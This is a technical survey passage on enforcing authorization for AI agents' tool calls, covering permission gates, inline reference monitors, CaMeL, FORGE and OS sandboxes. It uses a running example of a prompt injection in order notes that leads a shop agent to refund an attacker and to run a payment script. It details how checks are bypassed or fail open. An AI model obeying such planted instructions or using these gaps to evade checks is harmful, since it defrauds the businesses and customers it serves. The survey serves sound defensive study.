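A mandatory policy may still require very little. Suppose the Claude SDK refuses to run the shop's refund tool. The quickest fix is to add the tool's name to the list of allowed tools, but the SDK will then approve every refund, whatever the destination. This capability gating can also disable a better check, because calls to an allowed tool never reach the approval callback. Anthropic warns that checks in the callback are then "silently bypassed". The TypeScript SDK issues a warning for this configuration but still allows the calls. Hooks do run for these calls, so Anthropic recommends putting the check in a hook.

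To guarantee per-call authorization, the dispatcher would have to require a rule about the arguments of every tool that can cause an effect. No framework can ensure that the rule is sensible, but it could reject a policy that names the refund tool and has no rule about where refunds may go.

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a runtime whose dispatcher has a built-in permission gate. Built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through one registry and one gate, which returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". If the model proposes several calls together, Metis resolves every "ask" before starting any permitted call. An agent that delegates work passes on a copy of the gate and a filtered list of tools.

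Yu tested the gate on five routes to a change of state: a built-in tool for writing files, a shell command, an alias, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. Each route had one authorized and one unauthorized case, and the gate decided all ten correctly. Yu checked only the gate's decisions and ran no tools, so the test is evidence that the routes lead to the same rules, but not that refusing an action prevents its effects. In a second experiment, a child agent with both the gate and the filtered list could not carry out an unauthorized action. The action succeeded when Yu removed both, but the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

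Metis also has a documented case of failing open. In its bypass mode, some fixed checks run first and then an optional classifier reviews the call. If the classifier breaks, the call proceeds. Yu argues that this is justified because the user explicitly chose to bypass permissions. That choice makes the behaviour less surprising, but an attacker who could crash the classifier would still benefit.

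### ScopeGate and the attacker's refund

ScopeGate, the checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to accompany the audit, is a small deterministic function that takes a proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny". Suppose the shop runs it from a LangChain wrapper. The policy lists the refund tool, the accounts from which the signed-in customer has paid, and a maximum refund of 200 dollars. In action (a), the model proposes a refund to the attacker's account, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

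1. *Scope.* ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. The refund tool is there, so the call continues. A tool missing from the policy would stop here.
2. *Allowed argument values.* The policy restricts the destination to a set of accounts, and the attacker's account is not one of them. ScopeGate denies the call and the refund function never runs.
3. *Money ceiling.* A call with a permitted destination would reach this step. The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
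4. *Idempotency key.* This is a label that lets the recipient recognize a repeated request. The policy can require one for tools with side effects, and the key must come from the application and not from the model.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every step, and treats any error along the way as a denial.

The idempotency step helps prevent duplicate refunds, but ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the application must still reuse the original request's key when it retries.

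The second step cannot enforce a rule that links two arguments, such as "the destination must be the account that paid for this order", because the published algorithm compares each argument with its own fixed set of values. If a customer has paid for one order from a personal account and another from an employer's, the policy would allow either order's refund to go to either account. This still stops the attacker in action (a) if the shop loads the accounts from its own records before the conversation begins. If the policy allowed every account that had ever paid the shop, the attacker could qualify by making a small purchase.

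Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in three main ways:

- Of 48 fixed attack inputs, it allowed none. They included account names with altered capitals or invisible characters, arguments of the wrong type, misspelled tool names and odd amounts of money.
- In an adaptive test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized attempts and ScopeGate allowed none. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were benign calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.
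- Of 10 benign calls, five from each of two models, it refused none.

Mellafe Zuvic also simulated payment agents with three models. Each model attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt.

These tests are very small. A checker that wrongly refused one benign call in four would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. The adaptive test used one attacking model and a short budget, and the same person wrote the checker and the fixed inputs. It is not surprising that altered account names failed, because the checker permits only exact matches. The tests give reasonable evidence that the code implements its rules, but much weaker evidence about whether a shop could write rules that fit its real refunds.

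Testing with the fixed inputs did reveal one serious mistake in an early version. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN, or "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number returns false. The early version refused amounts greater than the ceiling, so NaN passed. The current version requires the amount to be finite and within range, so it refuses NaN. The mistake illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred rules that define what is allowed over rules that define what is prohibited. It also supports Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse, since the whole algorithm fits in about 20 lines and an early version still failed open.

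### Scanning arguments for signs of attack

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) takes a broader approach with less setup. A developer adds two lines of code, and AEGIS patches the agent libraries it finds while the program is running. It supports 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. When a model's response contains a tool call, the patched library sends the name and arguments to a separate server and waits. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, including nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks. It then applies the developer's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

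AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its authors' test suite. It also blocked 6 of 500 benign calls, a false positive rate of 1.2 percent. All six were database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack on databases. The checks added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, which is negligible when a model often takes seconds to respond. Speed is therefore a weak objection to checking every call, at least for checks like these that do not consult another model.

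The attack results are less informative about authorization. The suite consists of recognizable techniques such as database injection, shell injection and attempts to read sensitive files. It has no category for a well-formed payment to the wrong account. The arguments in action (a) are an order number, an amount and an account number, and the default patterns would probably not flag them. The server might still hold the refund for review if it classed the tool as high-risk. The shop could also write a policy restricting the destination, but then the protection would come from the shop's rule, as it does in ScopeGate.

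Patching the libraries also makes the check easy to add, but it is still optional because a developer can leave out the two lines that call it. Yuan and colleagues also exclude attacks that bypass the patched client.

Errico's AARM is only a specification, so it has no comparable test results. It requires a monitor to be able to permit or deny a call, or defer it when the context is too ambiguous for a decision. For monitors inside the agent's runtime, it recommends failing closed but leaves the choice to the implementer. Errico acknowledges that these monitors are easier to bypass than a gateway and miss native code and tools added after the developer installed the monitor.

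The specification suggests connecting the monitor to LangChain through the callback that runs when a tool starts, but by default this callback cannot stop a call. A shop that followed the suggestion without changing LangChain's defaults would still pay the attacker's refund after recording it.

### The script in action (b)

All of these designs can stop action (a) if the refund rule is correct, but a check attached only to the refund tool never runs during action (b).

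Anthropic's own example of a hook has the same gap. The hook stops the SDK's file-editing tools from changing *.env*, a file of secrets, but Anthropic notes that it does not run if the model writes to the file with a shell command. A deny rule for a protected directory covers more because it also recognizes some shell commands that write files. However, according to Anthropic, a script that opens the files itself can still write to the directory.

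If the shop ran its check on the shell tool too, the check would see only the command. Each system handles this differently:

- ScopeGate would deny the call if the shell tool were missing from the policy, which amounts to taking the shell away. If the policy listed the tool with a set of permitted commands, the script would fail, but so would any useful command that nobody had thought to include.
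- AEGIS has patterns for shell metacharacters and for download commands followed by a web address, so it might catch a crude script typed directly into the command. A command that runs a saved file need not contain either.
- Microsoft's toolkit judges calls one at a time. An agent could save the script in one call and run it in the next, and neither call on its own would look like a refund. Microsoft plans to add rules for sequences of calls.
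- An approval step shows the command to a person, who may recognize a payment request if the script is short and readable. If the command only names a file, the reviewer would have to open it.

Metis sends shell commands through the same gate as other tools, but Yu lists as a limitation that the gate can miss equivalent effects. The script also runs on the same machine as the dispatcher and may be able to interfere with the check.

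Framework makers generally respond by recommending another layer. For shell commands that write to protected files, Anthropic refers developers to a sandbox enforced by the operating system. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends independent limits on files, network access and identity in addition to checks on tool calls. If the shop needs a general-purpose shell, it cannot rely on the dispatcher alone.

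## The view that checks should be inserted into the program automatically

Supporters of automatic insertion want a tool to put a check before every operation in the program that matters for security. The developer writes the program without checks, someone writes the policy separately, and a rewriting tool or compiler combines the two. Developers can't forget a check because they don't add checks by hand. In the shop, the policy might name the library function that sends requests to the payment provider. The tool would then put a check before every call to that function, whether the call is in the refund tool, a monthly batch job or a tool that a colleague adds next year. A dispatcher, by contrast, checks only what the model requests by name.

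Checks added in this way form an inline reference monitor. In *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, Schneider, Morrisett and Harper argue that it can enforce rules an operating system cannot. The operating system takes control when a program makes a system call, so its rules can cover files and network connections but not refunds. A check inside the program can refer to any function or value the program uses. They cite the Melissa and Love Bug viruses, which were scripts hidden in emails. The mail program ran the script with all the recipient's privileges, and the operating system had no opportunity to block it. The support agent is in much the same position as that mail program.

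The policy for an inline reference monitor has three parts. Security events are the operations that need a check, such as a payment request. Security state is the information the monitor stores about earlier events, such as the total refunded today. Security updates are the code that runs at each event. This code might add the new amount to the total and block the request if the total is too high.

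### Security automata

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in this run. It does not know what will happen next or what would have happened in a different run. Write σ for one execution, meaning a sequence of steps. An enforceable policy must then meet three conditions:

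- There is a test *P* on single executions, and a program satisfies the policy exactly when *P*(σ) holds for every execution σ the program can have.
- If *P* fails for a finite execution τ, it also fails for every continuation of τ, so nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
- If *P* fails for σ, it already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Access control is one, since the bad thing is an unauthorized operation. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because however long the shop has delayed, it could still pay tomorrow.

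A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. "The shop pays valid claims within 14 days" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a maximum waiting time for a shared resource.

Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Whether a delivery note influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the note had been different, and a single run does not contain that information. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that excludes the influence, which also stops some harmless runs.

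Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. An automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and each program step. Before the program takes a step, the monitor looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, the program proceeds and the automaton changes state. Otherwise the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A small change turns it into a rule for agents, "no outside email after reading an untrusted document":

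| Current state | Read an untrusted document | Send an outside email | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow; go to Exposed | Allow; stay in Clean | Allow; stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Allow; stay in Exposed | No transition; stop the program | Allow; stay in Exposed |

Suppose the support agent is handling the order with the planted note, and the policy counts customers' text as untrusted:

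1. The agent reads the shop's own returns policy. The automaton stays in Clean.
2. It emails the customer to acknowledge the complaint. The automaton is in Clean, so the email goes out.
3. It looks up the order and receives the delivery notes. The automaton moves to Exposed.
4. It sends a refund to the attacker's account. The policy does not mention refunds, so the money moves.
5. It tries to email the customer again. Exposed has no transition for this step, so the monitor stops the program.

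This policy is too weak for the shop because it ignores the refund. It is also too strict. Almost every order contains text a customer wrote, so the agent could almost never send a confirmation after looking up an order. The first problem is easy to fix by adding a second automaton for refunds, since monitors that run together enforce all their policies. The second problem comes from replacing an information-flow rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce.

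Schneider also warned that whoever writes the policy has to find every way to send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the agent's program sends email through a library that the definition of "send" leaves out, the automaton does not change state or stop the email.

### Inserting an automaton into a program

Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, built two tools that put security automata into finished programs. One worked on machine code for Intel x86 processors and the other on Java bytecode, the intermediate code that a Java virtual machine runs. Both tools follow the same procedure:

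1. Insert a copy of the automaton before every instruction.
2. Work out which of the automaton's conditions the instruction already settles. An addition, for example, is neither a file read nor a message.
3. Delete the transitions that cannot apply. Before an addition, the policy on file reads and messages usually leaves nothing to do.
4. Translate whatever remains into ordinary instructions.

To enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file, the Java tool added two instructions before the file read to record it. It added three more before the send to check that record and halt the program if a read has occurred.

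The program must not be able to change the record or jump past the check. Java's type safety prevents both, because the program cannot name the added variable or jump into the added code. Machine code lacks this protection, so the x86 tool also inserted checks on memory writes and jumps. To save time, it skipped those checks where the compiler should keep a pointer within the program's stack. Other researchers later found that a function could allocate unused memory over and over until the stack pointer reached memory of the attacker's choosing, and the tool would allow the write.

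When the x86 tool added only memory protection, three test programs took 3.64, 1.65 and 1.36 times as long to run as the originals. With a specialized tool for the same job, they took 2.38, 1.58 and 1.33 times as long. The Java tool did better. Erlingsson and Schneider used it to reproduce the checks of Java's own Security Manager and found no statistical difference in overhead between the two. The components written for the x86 tool came to about 5,000 lines, which is small enough that they could plausibly meet Anderson's third requirement.

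Even so, Erlingsson and Schneider concluded that neither tool could become practical. Machine code has no explicit functions, so policy writers had to recognize function calls from patterns of instructions. The policy language also could not store text in the automaton's state, which made it awkward to require that the same string appear in several operations. The shop's rule that a refund must go to the account that paid is one such requirement.

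The second generation of tools had a policy language that was easier to use, but worked only on Java bytecode, which keeps the names of classes and functions. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) used inline monitors to implement a policy that grants or denies access based on the chain of function calls that led to a request. One of its two versions was competitive with Java's built-in implementation.

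A rewriter that removes unnecessary checks produces faster programs, but the rewriter itself is larger, and a bug in it could remove a check that the policy needs. Schneider and colleagues propose that the rewriter also produce a certificate, a machine-checkable argument that the new program obeys the policy. A small separate checker can verify the certificate, so the rewriter no longer has to be trusted.

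### Suppressing and inserting actions

Stopping the whole program is a blunt response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions and compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's theory. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can do all three.

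Their main example is a market in which a customer must pay for any apples taken. If the customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment while the customer browses, then releases "take" and "pay" together once the customer takes the number of apples paid for. The shop could similarly enforce a policy of refunding only parcels that the carrier confirms as lost. If the agent issues a refund before the confirmation arrives, a truncation automaton has to stop the program at once, whereas an edit automaton can hold the refund and let the agent continue. The edit automaton then releases the refund if the carrier confirms the loss, or discards it if the carrier reports a delivery.

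How much this adds depends on how strictly the monitor must leave a well-behaved program alone. If the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it looks at the next one, and the program may act in any order, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. If the monitor may delay actions as long as the final result is equivalent, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite executions that a computer can test. It holds actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them.

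The stronger result is of limited use for agents. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often need to see what one action returns before they can choose the next, so that action can't be delayed. The support agent can carry on while a refund is held, but it can't continue a conversation about an order until it has looked the order up. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea where delay is possible, by holding doubtful file changes and network requests at the edge of a virtual machine.

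### Code that the rewriter never saw

Inserted checks don't cover code that never went through the tool. *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor* (2008) explains that it is fairly easy to show that a monitor sees every relevant event when the monitor is part of the system that runs the program, or of its trusted libraries. Establishing complete mediation takes more work when a tool rewrites untrusted applications instead. The Java tool from 1999, for instance, was safe only if the policy also banned dynamic class loading, which brings new code into a running program, and reflection, which lets a program pick a function by name while it runs.

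Android was a large-scale trial of the idea, because users wanted to restrict apps without modifying the phone's operating system. Aurasium repackaged finished apps with code that watched for actions such as covert text messages to premium numbers. I-ARM-Droid rewrote an app's bytecode so that selected calls went to checking code first. Hao and others (2013) found that some rewriters did not give effective control over calls to the programming interface, and described attacks on them. A tool that rewrites only bytecode also doesn't change an app's native code, which is already compiled for the processor.

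For the shop, an inline monitor handles action (a) well. The rewriter inserts a check before the payment request, where the destination account and order number are both available. The check blocks payment to the attacker's account even if the refund tool's author never thought about authorization.

Action (b) is different because the shell starts a new process, which runs a script that the model wrote a moment earlier and the rewriter has never processed. The shop has no good options. It could treat starting a process as a security event and forbid it, but that removes the shell. It could rewrite every script before running it, but a script can call compiled programs, and those would need a rewriter for machine code. At that level a payment is encrypted bytes going to a network connection, so the check would lack the detail that made it worth inserting.

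### Plans that run inside an interpreter

In CaMeL, a 2025 design, a model writes its plan as a small program instead of an arbitrary script, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter performs a check before every tool call, so the program doesn't need to be rewritten in a separate step and developers don't have to remember to add checks. Schneider and colleagues had already pointed out that an interpreter can include any check that a reference monitor could make. The only concern they raised was speed, which matters little for an agent.

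CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request but not the contents of documents or tool results. A second model extracts values from the untrusted text but cannot call tools. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the interpreter records where each value came from and what it depends on, and applies security policies at tool calls. For the lost parcel, the plan might look up the order, take the paying account from the result and refund that account. The planted note arrives after the plan is fixed, so it cannot add another refund.

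Suppose the plan instead asked the second model to find the customer's preferred account in the order. The attacker's account number would then reach the refund call, labeled as coming from the delivery notes. A policy that accepts destinations only from the payment record would block it, but the shop has to write that policy. The "user" here is also a customer, so CaMeL doesn't protect against a customer who lies in the original request.

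The same design makes action (b) less likely, because the planning model does not read the note containing the request for the script. If the plan passed text from the notes to the shell, a policy on the shell tool could reject that text because of its label. But once the interpreter allows a shell command, it cannot observe what the command does.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5 percent of the user's tasks, about half as many as with them off. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. The paper also introduces Randori, whose interpreter comes with a proof that it follows its formal specification. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison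 comes from Randori's own designers and covers one set of 16 tasks, but it suggests that much of the drop in CaMeL's task completion came from its particular design rather than from checking every call.

The study also found a way around CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL's interpreter checks every tool call inside a plan, but when a plan fails, the loop that requests a new one runs outside the interpreter. Each new attempt starts without any labels, although it depends on error messages from the previous attempt. If an attacker could influence an error message, CaMeL would not record that influence.

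Other successors address different gaps:

- *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the plans use a subset of Python and inherit some of its awkward features, including reflection. It proposes a dedicated language without reflection, which would build in the ban that the 1999 Java tool needed.
- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers agents that delegate to other agents. Values from tools must travel to the second agent as labelled variables, so its planning model cannot read them as instructions. The design can apply detailed policies across all the agents, though its evaluation used only a trivial policy.
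- *CaMeLoT* (2026) observes that CaMeL judges each call on its own and has no natural way to express liveness, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation". It adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and verifies plans before they run. Schneider's limit on monitors does not apply to such a check, since the text of a plan describes all its possible executions.

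All these designs need a plan before the agent has seen much of its data. That suits a refund, but is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the plans in both settings:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

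A plan with 41 calls favours automatic insertion, because adding the checks by hand would be impractical. The number of branches is a bigger concern, because an attacker who controls part of the screen cannot add steps to the plan but may be able to influence which existing steps the agent takes.

### Compiling a policy into checks

Several systems from 2026 compile the policy without changing how the agent works. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which takes rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases, and can also translate them from ordinary English. While the agent runs, FORGE builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Just before an action takes effect, FORGE evaluates the rules against this graph.

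One of its rules improves on the two-state automaton:

Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside if the action depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The dependence can pass through any number of steps, so an email that depends on a summary of a stranger's document is tainted. The shop's agent could still send a confirmation after reading a customer's note, as long as no sensitive data had influenced the confirmation.

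Datalog can also relate one argument to another. For action (a), the shop could allow a refund only if its records show that this account paid for this order. ScopeGate's published algorithm cannot express that rule. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE let through about as many attacks as an existing information-flow defence but completed substantially more of the users' tasks.

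FORGE relies on its instrumentation to intercept every action and record the facts correctly. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing record depends on how the rule is written. If the instrumentation fails to record that a document was untrusted, the rule above does not fire, and the email goes out unless another rule or the default blocks it. If a rule requires a recorded approval, a missing record leads to a refusal. FORGE leaves the default to each deployment, so the shop would be wise to make it refusal and to write a refund rule that requires a recorded approval.

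In action (b), FORGE could refuse any shell command that depends on a customer's text. This would block most uses of the shell, since the agent has usually read an order by then. If the policy allowed the command, FORGE would not detect the payment request inside the script unless the instrumentation also covered the script's process.

A correct compiler also cannot make up for a wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that the guarantees of recent policy systems all depend on someone supplying a correct policy, and treats reliable translation from natural language as an unsolved problem. If a shop manager writes "refund only the customer's own account" and the translated policy accepts any account the customer names, the compiler will insert that faulty check before every refund.

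### Verifying checks that developers wrote

A prototype from Brown University lets developers add the checks and uses a program to confirm that they did. It is meant for third-party tools, whose descriptions may be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but also sends usage statistics over the network.

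The tool's developer replaces each risky operation, such as writing a file, with a version wrapped in a small sandbox. Each call sets its own sandbox rules, so one call may write only to the project folder and another may have no network access. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, then lists every effect the tool could have. It also checks that each effect goes through a sandbox and that nothing in the code can alter the rules before they reach the sandbox. The agent's application receives this list and refuses the tool if it has an unprotected effect that the policy does not allow. In most frameworks, a forgotten check would instead leave the tool unsafe.

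Adam and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool server written in the language Rust, with three scenarios in a harmless and a harmful version each:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

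The fixed sandbox blocked a legitimate change to a configuration file and missed two leaks. Code analysis alone could not tell which folder a tool would write to, so it refused every write. Six replayed sessions show that the combination can work, but are too few to show how often it would fail. The experiment assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where code analysis is harder and would reject more legitimate calls. For a remote server, the application would also need proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined.

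The prototype would not stop action (a), because it controls network access by domain name and a legitimate refund goes to the same payment provider as a fraudulent one. It handles action (b) better. The analyser cannot inspect the code in shell commands, so the prototype runs them in a separate process, keeps their file changes temporary until they pass a check, and sends their network traffic through a proxy. If the policy for the shell tool leaves out the payment provider's domain, the script cannot reach the provider. This works whatever language the model wrote the script in, because the restriction applies to the whole process and does not depend on analysing the code.

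## The view that the operating system should confine the agent

The Brown prototype contained shell commands by restricting the process they ran in. Supporters of sandboxes would apply that method to the agent's programs generally. To read a file, start another program or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. This applies to a script the model has just written as well as to the refund tool. A rule enforced at the kernel therefore covers every program inside the sandbox, in any language, and tool writers don't have to remember to call a security check.

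Anthropic makes this argument for the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code checks a command's text against its permission rules before running it. The operating system restricts the running process, so the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

Hempel and colleagues add that putting checks in a framework requires modifying the agent, which rules out closed-source products, and that someone has to re-establish the guarantee after each update. If the agent runs inside an isolation boundary with a few known exits, complete mediation no longer depends on how the agent was built.

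### Five mechanisms

Sandboxes usually combine several mechanisms, because each one leaves gaps.

A system-call filter is a small program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number and arguments and can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter. A filter can block whole kinds of operation, such as mounting a disk, but it can't allow one file and block another, because a program opens a file by passing a pointer to the file's name in memory, and filters can't follow pointers. The documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and offers it as a component for building one.

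Kernel file-access rules fill this gap. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature that lets any process, even without administrator rights, restrict its own access to files and the network. A sandbox can use it to make some folders read-only and hide others before the agent starts. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework does a similar job.

Namespaces give a process its own view of the machine's resources. On Linux, Claude Code puts sandboxed commands in a network namespace that has no connection to the user's network, so the commands have no direct route out.

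With all three mechanisms, the agent's programs share a kernel with the rest of the machine, and a bug in that kernel could let them escape. A virtual machine gives them their own kernel and relies on the processor's hardware to keep it separate from the host's.

Most agents need some network access, so many sandboxes allow it only through a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's programs can't alter it. In Claude Code, the proxy checks each connection's hostname against the list. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can restrict where data is sent but not which data is sent.

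### Lessons from early system-call monitors

Researchers have tried to confine programs by restricting their system calls since the 1990s. One early motivation, according to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), was that web browsers opened PostScript documents in Ghostscript, a viewer that let a document read and write other files and start processes. Researchers proposed a monitor that would inspect the viewer's system calls and block the dangerous ones.

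These monitors were hard to get right. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) described several rounds of building one and warned that overlooking the pitfalls could make such a tool easy to circumvent. A monitor beside the kernel has to determine separately which file or connection a call refers to, and its result can differ from the kernel's. For example, the monitor might read a harmless file name from the program's memory and approve it, and another thread of the same program could then replace the name before the kernel reads it. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated such timing attacks against three systems.

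Designers learned to make the decision inside the kernel, once the kernel has determined which object the program will get, as Landlock does. System-call filters avoid the timing problem by never following pointers. Monitors outside the kernel remain unreliable. Dionysiou found that recent ones, which rewrite a program's machine code to catch its system calls, still cannot catch them all.

### Codex, Claude Code and OpenShell

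Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. OpenShell is an open-source runtime from NVIDIA that can run Codex, Claude Code and other agents inside a sandbox. The table lists the defaults as the makers describe them.

| | Codex (local) | Claude Code | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | Yes | No | Yes, for any agent started in it |
| What it confines | Commands that the model writes | Shell commands and the processes they start | The whole agent |
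| Where programs can write | The workspace, including temporary folders | The working directory and a temporary folder | The working directory and a temporary folder |
| Network access | Off | No hosts until a user or setting allows them | Only hosts that the policy lists |

Codex asks the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, some folders inside the workspace are read-only, including the one that holds Codex's own settings. Enabling the network gives every command unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on an optional proxy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter policy for the company's own use of Codex, which allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

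In Claude Code, the sandbox is itself optional, but a user turns it on once rather than for each tool, and an administrator can require it for everyone in an organization. If a package the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, so it fails open. The model can also propose rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve this, but a rule that allows a command such as *curl*, which sends web requests, also allows it to run unsandboxed. Anthropic provides settings that prevent both kinds of unsandboxed execution.

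The sandbox has other gaps. Claude Code's file-editing tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or similar boundary to cover everything.

OpenShell has stricter network rules. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a connection must go to a listed host and port and come from a program allowed to use them. OpenShell records each program's fingerprint on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. It can also decrypt web traffic and apply rules to individual requests, for example to allow reading but not deleting. By default, it logs violations of these request rules but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA suggests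 starting with this setting and switching to enforcement after checking the rules against real traffic, but a busy team could easily forget to switch.

A host missing from the policy, on the other hand, is hard to overlook. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists full coverage for Claude Code and none for Codex, so Codex cannot reach OpenAI's models until someone writes a policy for it. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same benefit in fail-safe defaults, which make such omissions easy to notice.

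### The shop's agent in a sandbox

The shop could run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that cannot reach the payment provider. This would stop action (b), as the Brown prototype does. The shop can also keep the payment key away from the script. Claude Code, for instance, has a setting that removes named variables from the environment of sandboxed commands.

This only works if the refund tool runs outside that sandbox, because the tool needs to reach the provider. Putting the whole agent in one sandbox would protect the shop less, because the shop would have to add the provider to the list of allowed hosts, and the script could then connect too. OpenShell can restrict a host to particular programs, but a policy can also allow a connection because the program's parent or an earlier ancestor is on the list. If the shop listed the agent's main program, a script started by that program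 could probably connect as well.

Any of these sandboxes would let action (a) through, as the Brown prototype does. OpenShell's request rules could confine the refund tool to the provider's refund address and stop it from changing the shop's payout settings, but a good refund and a bad one use the same address and method.

### AgentBouncer

A fixed list is also hard to write for an open-ended task, because nobody knows in advance which operations the task will need. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) measured this problem for agents that fix software bugs. When they allowed only the operations on a general preset list, none of their 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 8.2 percent of its tasks instead of 72.9 percent. AgentBouncer therefore passes unlisted operations to a language model.

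The kernel pauses each file, program, network and process operation and hands it to AgentBouncer, which runs as a separate process. AgentBouncer turns the operation into an access request that names the operation, the resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then goes through these steps:

1. If the model has already decided the same request during this task, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
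2. If the preset profile covers the request, the profile decides. The default profile has 60 entries, all of which allow something, such as running standard system programs.
3. If the model earlier approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that contains the resource, AgentBouncer allows the request.
4. Otherwise it asks the model, which receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

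The model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary an operation looks, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. The model can therefore allow an operation for one task and refuse it for another. For example, an agent may edit the shell's startup file if it was told to add a folder to the user's search path, but not if it was told to update some documentation. A refused operation fails with a permission error before it has any effect. Web requests go through a decrypting proxy so that the model can judge their addresses and contents.

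Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer while an agent worked on a real bug. They combined 85 attack goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting system files, with four attack methods: an instruction planted in the task, a tool that does more than its description states, a malicious script already on the machine, and repository code that launches an attack when the agent runs the tests. They compared AgentBouncer with several other defences, including Drift, which checks tool calls against a plan, and AgentSentinel, which monitors operating system events and kills a process after it does something harmful.

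| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer, preset profile only | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

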